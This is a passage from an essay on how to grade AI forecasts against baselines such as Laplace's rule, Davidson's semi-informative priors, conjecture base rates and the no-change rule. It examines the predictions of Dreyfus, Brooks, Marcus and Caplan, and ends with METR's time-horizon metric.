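The favourable verdict depends on what the project was supposed to deliver. If it was only the promised "significant advance", the organisers were hardly late, because Simon and Newell came to the workshop with a program that could prove theorems in logic. If the goal was a machine that uses language, success took more than sixty years instead of two months, nearly 400 times the schedule. That is much longer than an ordinary overrun like that of Kahneman's curriculum, which took about four times as long as planned.

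Davidson's class of scientific fields gives a third answer. Its median time to success is 75 years, which counted from 1956 gives 2031, so by this measure the effort to build human-level AI isn't late yet. But the median covers only fields that succeeded and leaves out those that are still trying or gave up. Davidson acknowledges this bias and tries to adjust for it in his more cautious estimate.

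The record of old forecasts helps a grader judge whether to trust a predicted date, while the record of scientific fields helps in judging whether the predicted achievement is possible and roughly how long such achievements take. To find out whether the Dartmouth organisers were worse than other scientists at estimating their own work, a grader needs to compare them with other research projects and decide what counts as the deliverable before counting the years.

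### Laplace's rule

All these counts give poor estimates when the event has never happened. Human-level AI has not arrived in any of the 70 years since 1956, and a frequency of 0 in 70 would make the chance of it arriving next year exactly zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with the opposite case, in which an event has happened every time. Someone who has watched the sun rise three times shouldn't be certain that it will rise a fourth time.

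Laplace assumed that the event has the same unknown chance p in every trial, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is therefore

1/(n + 2)

The chance that the next k trials all fail is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

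(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+k)/(n+k+1) = (n+1)/(n+k+1)

So the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is

k/(n + k + 1)

With n = 70 and k = 20, this is 20/91, so the rule gives a 22% chance that human-level AI will arrive between 2027 and 2046.

The formula also implies that the median wait is always about as long as the wait so far, because the chance reaches one half when k = n + 1. Someone who followed the rule would have predicted a median wait of 20 years in 1975 and would predict 71 years now.

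Applying the rule requires a judgment about when the trials began. The start should be the point before which failure is little evidence about the chances afterwards. Davidson discusses several possible start dates, and the last column shows the rule's result for each as of the end of 2026.

| Start | Reason for choosing it | Chance by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable | 43% |
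| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop | 22% |
| 1945 | The first digital computer | 20% |
| 1800 | The Industrial Revolution | 8% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols | 5% |

Someone could choose an even earlier start date, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Davidson replies that technology advances much faster now than in ancient times, so an ancient year should count as only a small fraction of a trial.

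The unit of trial also matters, mainly when the record is short. Counting months instead of years gives 240/1081, which is still 22%, because the numbers of past and future trials grow in the same proportion. But in 1956, with no failures on record, the rule gave a 91% chance of success within ten years if a trial was a year, 99% if it was a month and 83% if it was two years. Nothing about AI depends on which unit we count in, so these figures can't all be sensible, and probably none of them is.

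Measuring trials by effort instead of time also changes today's estimate. If a trial is a year of work by one researcher, a field that does as much work in the next 20 years as in the previous 70 has about a 50% chance of success by 2046. In 2021, Davidson applied Laplace's rule to three definitions of a trial and got chances of human-level AI by 2036 ranging from 14% to 71%.

Laplace's rule can't serve as a baseline for judging the field's founders because the probabilities it gave in the early years were too high. In 1960, after four failed years, it gave a chance of 20/25, or 80%, that human-level AI would arrive by 1980. Simon's claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years looks almost moderate by comparison. He was wrong, but comparing his claim with such a high probability can't show how reckless it was.

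### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson traced the problem to the two imaginary trials. One success and one failure mean a 50% chance of success in the first year, although everyone knows that ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. He kept the rest of Laplace's reasoning and made four inputs explicit:

- the chance of success on the first trial, before anyone has failed
- the number of imaginary successes, which controls how quickly failures lower that chance
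- the start date
- the definition of a trial

If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N and there is one imaginary success, the chance of success within k more trials after n failures becomes

k/(N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. The chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is exactly one half, so choosing N = 300 means thinking, in 1956, that human-level AI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years.

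The number of imaginary successes measures how firmly the forecaster holds the starting chance. If the starting chance is 1/100 a year and 50 years of failure follow, the yearly chance falls to 1/150 with one imaginary success, to only 1/105 with ten, and to 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson prefers a value between one half and one, because 50 failures aren't very surprising at 1% a year but should still have some effect on the estimate.

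He took the starting chance from the reference classes. The next table gives the results of his formula for each starting chance as of the end of 2026, assuming a start in 1956 and one imaginary success.

| Starting chance per year | Where it comes from | Chance by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Laplace's rule | 22% |
| 1/50 | Scientific fields, optimistic estimate | 14% |
| 1/100 | Upper limit from technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | 11% |
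| 1/130 | Upper limit from transformative technologies | 9% |
| 1/170 | Mathematical conjectures | 8% |
| 1/300 | Scientific fields, cautious estimate | 5% |
| 1/3000 | Scientific fields, lower limit | 0.6% |

A method that makes AI look likely should not make every other ambitious technology look likely too, and the limit of 1/100 guards against this. By Davidson's count, scientific fields in 2020 were trying to build about ten technologies that could transform society. If each had a 1% chance of arriving in any year, about one would arrive every decade, and he expected fewer than half that many.

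Davidson considers scientific fields the most informative class and conjectures the least, although the data on conjectures are the best. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on about 1/300, adding that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. In Epoch AI's guide to the report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the author agrees that the choice of classes greatly affects the conclusion.

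His final estimate gave 30% weight each to versions of the model that measured trials in years, research effort and computing power, and 10% to the possibility that human-level AI is impossible. Research effort and computing power were growing fast, so many more of those trials lay ahead. This raised his central estimate from 4% to 8% when he used research effort, and to 15% when he used computing power. The mixture gave an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

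The popular argument from past failures to build human-level AI is weak if the chance of success was low to begin with. Similarly, a traveller who expected rain once in 50 days learns little from ten dry ones. If the starting chance is 1/300 a year, 70 years without human-level AI lower it only to 1/370. So a forecaster who puts the chance of human-level AI by 2036 much below 5% must have had a low estimate before the field began, because 70 years of failure wouldn't lower a higher one enough.

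A reader commenting on the copy of the guide on the forum Less Wrong argued that AI research had no clear first trial with a sensible probability of success, and that the estimate is therefore useless. The objection has some merit, since nobody in 1956 could have measured that probability. But even if forecasters refuse to choose a starting probability, the dates they give will usually imply one, and Davidson at least shows where his came from. He also argues that the result depends on the inputs, not on treating research as a series of separate trials.

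A more serious weakness, which Davidson himself pointed out, is that the method ignores what AI systems can do. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term chances too high, because the best systems were nowhere near human level. By late 2026, machines that prove famous theorems are evidence in the other direction, and someone who still used 8% would be ignoring most of what is known. The figure is still a fair baseline for forecasts made in 2021, because it uses only information available then. A forecaster who claimed to know more about AI than how much time had passed should have been able to beat it.

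### Reference class tennis

Disputes over the right class can go on indefinitely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls them "reference class tennis". In his account, each side cites its favourite class to end the discussion, even though the new case is less like the members of that class than they are like one another. In 2012 he accused Karnofsky of doing this by suggesting that advanced AI might work like Google Maps, which plans a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would differ far more from Google Maps than Google Maps does from other programs that give advice, and that plenty of software gives no advice at all.

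Karnofsky answered that he and Yudkowsky differed about how useful such comparisons are. Another participant in the debate objected that Yudkowsky was choosing a reference class too. By insisting on arguing through the details, he had put AI in the class of things that people predict best by ignoring how similar things turned out. Yudkowsky compared this to calling atheism a religion. The objector was right that ignoring past cases needs a defence, and that past cases are the natural place to look for one, but naming a class doesn't oblige anyone to accept it.

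Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wanted to drop the phrase "outside view". He had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. The evidence that outside views work comes mostly from reference classes with many similar members, and he thought people were using the phrase to make untested methods seem credible. He asked them to name the method instead. He counted Davidson's four classes as a genuine outside view.

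Yudkowsky doubted that new words would help, since people would start calling everything a reference class. He proposed treating a comparison as an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. By this standard, a student who estimates when she will finish this year's Christmas shopping from the dates she finished in previous years is using a reference class.

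Other people thought the proposal went too far. One pointed out that even the shopper makes a judgment when she assumes this year resembles the last ten, so the difference is one of degree. Another said that most speakers make clear which method they mean, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough. He also thought that intellectuals in general still neglect past frequencies, and that people who gave up bad outside views might replace them with worse guesses. Kokotajlo answered that he objected only to bundling the methods together.

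Most of the reference classes proposed for human-level AI are analogies by Yudkowsky's test. For example, conjectures resemble one another far more than any of them resembles a machine that can do all human work. Earlier forecasts of human-level AI come closest to passing, because a new forecast of the same event is much like an old one, but that single event settles all of them. An analogy can still be useful when a grader has nothing better, as long as the grader reports the range across several analogies and not only the favourite.

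### Whether AI risk has a class at all

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that there is no usable reference class for forecasts of human extinction from AI, which governments might use to justify costly laws. They place predictions on a spectrum. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones, past car accidents are a good guide, and past political crises are a rough one. They place extinction from AI beyond even political crises. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

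They also doubt that a forecaster's record on other questions can fill the gap. If someone who is excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. A grader would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster will have the better Brier score.

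That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance variation in the questions outweighs the tiny difference between the forecasters. If they answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. This is a strong reason to insist on shared questions, but it doesn't help with forecasts of extinction, since nobody will ever have a hundred thousand settled questions of that kind.

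Freitas-Groff (2023) applied reference classes to the same problem. His starting estimate for extinction caused by human-level AI by 2070 ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he interpreted them. He concluded that past cases offer a non-speculative reason for concern, though most of them don't make extinction more likely than not. The top estimate is more than 1,600 times the bottom one, a spread that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Both views can be right, because a government can't use a range that wide to decide how much to spend, but treating the chance as zero is also a choice, and most of the classes don't support it.

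Defenders of such forecasts say that people can use numbers to state their disagreements precisely even when no good reference class exists. That seems true in a debate, but Narayanan and Kapoor object to using the numbers to justify policy. Their argument applies less to judging past predictions about AI, which were mostly about nearer and more ordinary events. The 1957 prediction of a computer chess champion had no exact precedent, but a grader can compare it with plenty of other research goals that had ten-year deadlines.

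### The Riemann hypothesis and the conjectures of 2026

Mathematical conjectures are the one class with good data. Bergal and colleagues took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was settled. Their statistical method counted each unsolved conjecture as having lasted at least as long as it had been open, which avoids the mistake of looking only at solved ones. The share still open halved about every 117 years, which corresponds to a 0.59% chance, or about 1 in 170, of being settled each year. They warned that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, and more likely to call a conjecture notable if it was hard.

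The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, was an old member of this class. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). By the start of 2026 it had been open for 166 years, so Laplace's rule gave a chance of 1/168, or 0.6%, that someone would settle it that year. The class gives the same figure only because the problem's age happened to be close to 170, and the two methods would disagree for a younger problem.

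On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

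A forecaster who said 0.6% in January has a Brier score of 0.99 on this question, nearly the worst possible. That doesn't mean the forecast was bad. If 170 problems each have a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year, the chance that somebody settles at least one is 63%. Calling the base rate absurd because of that one problem is the same mistake as judging a field by its most famous failures. A fair grader would score the 0.6% forecast on all 170 problems.

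Other open problems were settled besides the Riemann hypothesis. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Alpöge had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about certain systems of polynomials, using a counterexample he found with AI. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had made ten further advances by 1 August, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Williams (2026) recounts that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

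At the old rate of 0.59% a year for each conjecture, we would expect 0.25 solutions in five months from a list of 100 open conjectures as notable as these. The chance of three or more is then about 1 in 500, rising to about 4% if the list has 300 conjectures. Both figures understate how likely such a cluster was, because people chose those five months after seeing what happened in them. But the list leaves out all the lesser problems solved in the same period.

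The calculation wrongly assumes that the three solutions are independent. AI models from two companies contributed to all of them, so multiplying the odds would repeat the error of counting 15 failed forecasts of one event as 15 separate failures. The solutions are better understood as consequences of a single change. The 0.59% comes from Bergal's data on how fast people settled conjectures without AI help, and a new way of working has now replaced that process.

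The old rate is still a fair baseline for grading old forecasts, because nobody in 2020 could have counted solutions by machines that didn't exist yet. Someone who in 2020 gave the Riemann hypothesis a 6% chance of being solved within ten years was repeating the base rate and deserves no credit for skill, but someone who gave it 30% deserves a lot.

New forecasts about the conjectures that remain open need a new rate, which again raises the problems of choosing a start date and a unit of trial. Restarting the count for Laplace's rule in 2026 would give each remaining conjecture a 50% chance in the first year, which is as absurd as it was in 1956. Attempts are probably a better unit than years. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) repeats a contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of them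 from a single prompt. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in "New Math from OpenAI", reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on a little under one in ten. This frequency counts failures, but it covers a mixture of problems, most of them far less prominent than the Riemann hypothesis, and it describes one model that will soon be out of date.

The conjectures have also become a poor reference class for forecasting human-level AI, which is how Bergal meant to use them. When people did all the solving, the rate at which conjectures were solved was independent evidence of how long hard intellectual problems take. Now that rate rises whenever AI improves, so using it as a past frequency would treat AI's recent progress as independent evidence. The solved conjectures are still strong evidence of what AI can do now, but forecasters should not use them as a base rate.

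## Assuming that nothing will change: the records of sceptics

The no-change rule, which predicts that the present state will continue, doesn't need a reference class or a start date. Someone following it in January 2026 would have predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would still be unproved in December. Sceptics about AI mostly make the same predictions as the rule, so it is the natural baseline for judging their records.

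Most things change slowly, so predicting no change is hard to beat over short periods, as the experts in Philip Tetlock's first tournament found. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), gives the battery-electric share of new cars sold in the United States for each quarter from early 2022 to autumn 2025. Predicting that each quarter's share would equal the previous quarter's would have been off by 0.7 percentage points on average. Predicting no change over three years would have been off by 2.8 points.

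The rule also does well on rare events, even against a forecaster who knows the true odds. Suppose an event has the same chance p of happening in any year. The rule says 0% every time and has an expected Brier score of p, while a forecaster who says p every time has an expected score of p(1 − p). The forecaster's skill score against the rule is therefore

1 − p(1 − p)/p = p

If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who knows that chance exactly gets a skill score of only 0.02. To do much better, the forecaster needs to know something about which year it will happen.

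The rule that nothing will change is less reliable over longer periods. For an event with a 2% yearly chance, it is right 98% of the time over one year, 82% over ten years, about half the time over 34 years and 13% over a century. In a forecast collected in *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the rule scored a perfect 0 and the 60% forecast scored 0.36. The rule failed in 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the prize problems. Someone who gave AI a 60% chance in both years would have averaged 0.26, against 0.5 for the rule.

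### What a correct "not yet" shows

A sceptic who says "not before 2030" makes the same prediction as the rule that nothing will change, for every year until then. If a list contains only such claims, the sceptic's hit rate must equal the rule's, so the skill score is zero even if every claim is correct. The State of AI Report avoids such claims for this reason: "Predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing."

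A sceptic who only matches the rule that nothing will change is still useful when others are doing much worse. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that he collected from executives in 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. An investor who believed Brooks instead of the executives would have been far better informed, but so would one who assumed that nothing would change.

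To do better than the rule that nothing will change, a sceptic has to make a prediction that doesn't follow from it. A sceptic can say which approach will fail and why, so that others can check the reason even if somebody reaches the goal by another route. A sceptic can also say when change will come.

### Dreyfus and the methods of the 1960s

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave reasons for his scepticism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he saw early successes on easy cases followed by slow progress. He thought this was because people don't search through long lists of possibilities. A good chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, and a listener uses the situation to work out what an ambiguous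 sentence means. Dreyfus argued that the programs of the time had nothing like these abilities.

Histories of AI differ in how they judge Dreyfus. Some gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus argued badly and that researchers rightly ignored him. Muehlhauser expected to agree, partly because Dreyfus had written his dissertation on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. After reading Dreyfus's report, Muehlhauser judged its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly answered it, and that those who did often misrepresented it. But he admits he can't know whether it would have convinced him in 1965, when it didn't convince the experts.

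Dreyfus's grade depends on what he meant by "digital computer". He often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer, but Muehlhauser points to other passages where he makes clear that he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day, which applied explicit rules to symbols. Dreyfus didn't number his claims, so any count is rough, but we can judge the four fields one at a time as of the end of 2026.

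| Field | Claim: rule-based programs will not master it | Claim: no digital computer can master it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Wrong | Wrong |
| Translation | Right | Wrong |
| Pattern recognition | Right | Wrong |
| Problem solving | Right | Wrong |

Dreyfus was right in three of the four fields if he meant rule-based programs, but wrong in all four if he meant digital computers in general, since digital computers now translate, recognise images and prove theorems. The no-change rule would have been right in all four fields if judged in 1975, and in none if judged today.

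Dreyfus's clearest mistake was about chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching an enormous number of positions, an old method run on a much faster computer. Dreyfus himself had lost to a program called Mac Hack in 1967, though he replied that he had only described the programs of 1965.

His success in the other fields also depends on which methods we count. Today's systems learn from examples, using networks of simple units that, as Brooks points out, researchers had developed by 1960. So one method of Dreyfus's day eventually worked, after decades of better training techniques and faster hardware, but it was not the one most researchers were using. Dreyfus had good reasons to doubt the dominant approach, and he deserves credit for them that we can't give to the no-change rule.

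### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a certain year. In others, he predicted that it would happen by a certain year, and he marked a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

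In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the latest edition, from summer 2026, Brooks settled seven predictions early and left 19 open. He gives no overall hit rate. In the table, each date counts as a separate claim, and Brooks gets the benefit of the doubt on vague ones.

| Kind of claim | Settled | Brooks right | No-change rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not before a certain year | 23 | 23 | 23 |
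| Not in his lifetime | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| By a certain year | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 33 | 30 (91%) | 28 (85%) |

Brooks and the rule could differ only on the nine claims with a "by" date. He did better than the rule on five of them. For example, he said that a private company would take people to the edge of space by 2018 and that astronauts would reach orbit on a US rocket by 2021, and both happened. He did worse on three. A second company didn't launch astronauts until 2024, two years later than he predicted. Tourist flights to the edge of space won't be running more than once a week this year. A conversational agent with long-term memory was not in wide use by 2025, in his judgment. He made three mistakes and the rule made five, so his skill score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.40.

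That score depends on a few generous grades. Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody was already working on it. He counts this as correct because large language models, which are based on a paper from June 2017, became the next big thing in 2023. He did date the change correctly, though he says he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be language models. But language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict grader would leave the claim open until the end of 2027, which lowers his skill to 0.25. Two of his other gains came from predicting that journalists would write about the limits of deep learning, and a handful of articles is enough to make that true. Without those gains too, Brooks has three mistakes and the rule has two.

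One open prediction has arguably failed already. Brooks said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early by his own reckoning. He doesn't count it as such a service, because remote staff help the cars when they get into difficulty and because pick-up and drop-off are less flexible than in an ordinary taxi.

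He is right that the executives of 2017 promised cars that needed no remote help. But he accepts remote help when judging another of his claims, that 50 large cities won't have driverless taxis before 2028, because he expects to be right either way. Applying one definition to both claims would be fairer. If Waymo's service counts, he and the no-change rule both lose a point, since their predictions were the same.

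Brooks says that, overall, he was a little too optimistic. He expected more progress than there has been on robots that can carry a parcel into a house or help an old person out of bed. He has made five new predictions for the decade to 2036, including that robot hands will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones. Assuming that nothing will change gives the same prediction about hands, but Brooks also gives reasons. He argues that the companies building human-shaped robots are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. If somebody succeeds with different data, Brooks will have shown the kind of skill that Dreyfus showed.

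### Marcus and the word "continue"

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and probably the best-known critic of today's AI, made 25 predictions for 2025 in *Review of past predictions* and sorted them by confidence. Thirteen say that something will "continue", such as made-up answers, unreliable reasoning or copyright lawsuits. Among the 17 he was most confident about, nine use "continue" and six more say that something dramatic won't happen, such as AI replacing a tenth of the workforce.

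By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, 16 of those 17 came true, or 94%. The no-change rule would have given the same answer on at least 15 of the 17, so at most two could be evidence of skill beyond it. He put his predictions of change in the less confident groups. For example, he thought 2025 "could well be" the year the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but they rose.

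Marcus also expected more attention to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with software that follows explicit rules. The Riemann proof loosely fits that description, since a neural network wrote it and a rule-following program checked it. He can claim some credit for this, although the network was a large language model, a type of system he had described as running out of room to improve.

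Gary Marcus made seven predictions for 2024 and judged them all "pretty much right on the money". A critic he had asked to review them gave him 3.25 out of 7. They disagreed most about his forecast of no massive advance, which he had spelled out as no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. The critic considered OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason through a problem before answering, the biggest advance in years. Marcus replied that his forecast had been risky because nearly everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent.

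Marcus was right by his own standard, since GPT-5 didn't come out until August 2025. In January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that it would come out that year, which scores 0.58 (lower is better), while a confident "no" scores 0. Marcus easily beat the market and tied with the rule that nothing will change. Two of his seven forecasts could have beaten the rule, because they predicted change. He correctly predicted a price war, and he said that 7 to 10 models would reach the level of GPT-4, where the critic counted more than 20.

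The largest grading of Marcus's record is by a programmer who posts as davegoldblatt. Its summary, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026), describes 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts, which the AI models Claude and ChatGPT scored as of 2 March 2026. Marcus's claims about specific technical faults scored best. In a discussion copied on frontpage, readers objected that no person had checked the verdicts, and davegoldblatt conceded that having a language model judge claims about language models was circular.

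Another problem is repetition. ChatGPT's part of the grading used 164 themes, which suggests that many of the 2,218 claims are much the same. A critic who writes every week that models still make things up is marked correct every week. Nobody seems to have calculated what the no-change rule would score on the same claims.

One reader in that discussion thought Marcus had become more accurate by keeping to criticisms that most people already accept, while leaving his grander forecasts impossible to test. The best known of these forecasts is that the AI boom will end in a crash, and the grading so far counts it against him. In August 2025, after GPT-5 was poorly received and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, talked of a bubble, Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *‘It’s almost tragic’* that events were validating Marcus. In November 2026 a post on *Marcus on AI* said that the bubble "may finally have popped".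 Because the forecast has no date, a fall in the markets in any year would confirm it. Marcus admits that he was "flat out wrong about investors" when he doubted that OpenAI could raise another large round in 2024.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a cycle in which a company shows off a new AI and then someone, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks. Alexander expected larger models to fix such failures. He bet on this against a reader who thought that AI would have trouble with precise requests until it reached human level, and in 2025 he declared that he had won. The no-change rule gives opposite results here depending on how a sceptic words the claim. The claim that models will still make silly mistakes has been true every year, but the claim that they will still make a particular mistake usually becomes false within a few years.

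Marcus has also made a bet with checkable terms. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, list ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. Someone betting for profit on Brundage's side would need to be more than about 91% sure of winning (20,000/22,000).

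Brundage needs AI to produce at least one of a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, because there are only seven other tasks. The mathematics of 2026 makes the discovery look much more plausible than it did at the time of the bet. Another task is to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check, and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that AI is close to that too. The judges do not have to decide until after the deadline.

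### Caplan's exams

The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 of 23 bets, usually by taking the safe side, and a rule that always took the safe side would have come close to that record. In *AI Bet!*, written just after ChatGPT got a D on his midterm exam in labour economics, he defended this habit by saying that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. According to Barnett in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Caplan that even a D would have been science fiction for most of his life. Caplan agreed that the result was impressive in some sense but couldn't get excited.

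Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, then challenged Caplan, who bet that no AI would get A's on five of his six most recent midterms by the end of January 2029. Under the no-change rule, AI would keep getting D's, which held true for three months. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reported that the newer GPT-4 had scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He suspected that the model had seen his answers online, so he tried an exam for a new course. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote "This is the real deal" after the model got the top score.

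The bet still has more than two years to run, but Caplan will almost certainly lose it. One loss in 24 wouldn't contradict his general view, since someone who is right 95% of the time should expect to lose about 1.2 of 24 bets. He deserves credit for testing his claim at once and publishing the result. But the frequency he relied on was a poor guide to this particular technology, and he learned more about it from two exams than from the history of overpromising.

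Barnett has also bet on slow progress. He and a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, once offered even odds that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would occur before 2026. These included a score above 80% on every part of MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. A market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?*, put their chance of winning at 8%. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about powerful AI for decades, bet thousands of dollars in 2016 that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo would not win its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and lost.

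### Ninety-nine hits and one miss

Hit rates give every question equal weight. A forecaster who says each year for a century that no disaster will happen, and is wrong once, has a hit rate of 99%. If the one miss was a devastating war, people who relied on that forecaster may think the record worthless. Someone who predicts disaster every year will be right about the war, but everyone else will pay for unneeded precautions in the remaining 99 years.

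We can compare the two with a simple model. Suppose precautions cost 1 unit in each year a forecaster gives a warning, and prevent the disaster completely. If the forecaster gives no warning in the disaster year, the damage is 5, 50 or 500 units.

| Forecaster | Years right out of 100 | Total cost if damage is 5 | If damage is 50 | If damage is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 99 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
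| Warns in ten years, including the right one | 91 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Warns every year | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the damage is 5, the ranking by cost is the same as the ranking by hit rate. At 50, the selective forecaster is best despite nine false alarms. At 500, the forecaster who never warns comes last, behind even the one who always does. In general, precautions are worth taking in a given year if

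chance of disaster > cost of precautions ÷ damage

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do more than 100 times as much damage as precautions cost, warning every year is better than never warning.

The model makes constant alarms look better than they are because it assumes that people keep responding to them. If people take precautions in only one year out of five, the expected cost for the forecaster who always warns is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 500 = 420, not much lower than the 500 expected without any precautions. Selective warnings are more useful because they help people decide when to act, but issuing them takes the same skill as predicting the date of a change.

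Weighting could change the verdict on Caplan too. If he loses the exam bet, his record will be 23 out of 24, or 96%. A grader who thinks AI progress matters enough to give that bet 30 times the weight of each of the others would score him 23 out of 53, or 43%. Neither figure is wrong, but a grader who picks the weight after seeing which bet he lost can produce almost any score. Weights, like difficulty ratings, should come from texts written at the time of the forecast.

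Caplan and Yudkowsky have a bet on the most extreme case, that AI will end the world by 2030. Under the terms that Caplan announced on Econlib (2017), he paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if it doesn't happen. Caplan noted that he couldn't collect his winnings if the world ended for any reason. The economist Scott Sumner commented that, apart from the publicity, this was just a loan, and the terms do amount to one at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be left to record it, so any record of extinction forecasts that people can read will show that the sceptics were right every time, whatever the true odds were.

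## Extending the trend: the records of optimists

Optimists about AI mostly predict that something will keep improving. The natural baseline for their predictions is the trend rule, which extends the recent rate of change. An optimist whose prediction only matches the trend rule gets no more credit for being right than a sceptic who says "not yet".

For a quantity that doubles at regular intervals, the rule is

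Future value = present value × 2^(t/d)

Here t is the time ahead and d is the doubling time. A quantity that starts at 10 and doubles every six months will reach 40 after a year.

Applying the formula takes judgment, because someone has to choose what to measure, which years to use and what shape of curve to extend. If the forecast is about an event, such as the arrival of human-level AI, they also have to decide which level on the curve corresponds to that event.

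### One series, several baselines

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, maintains probably the best-known trend line in AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert would need. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

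Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and doesn't mean the AI works for two hours or can do every job that takes a person two hours.

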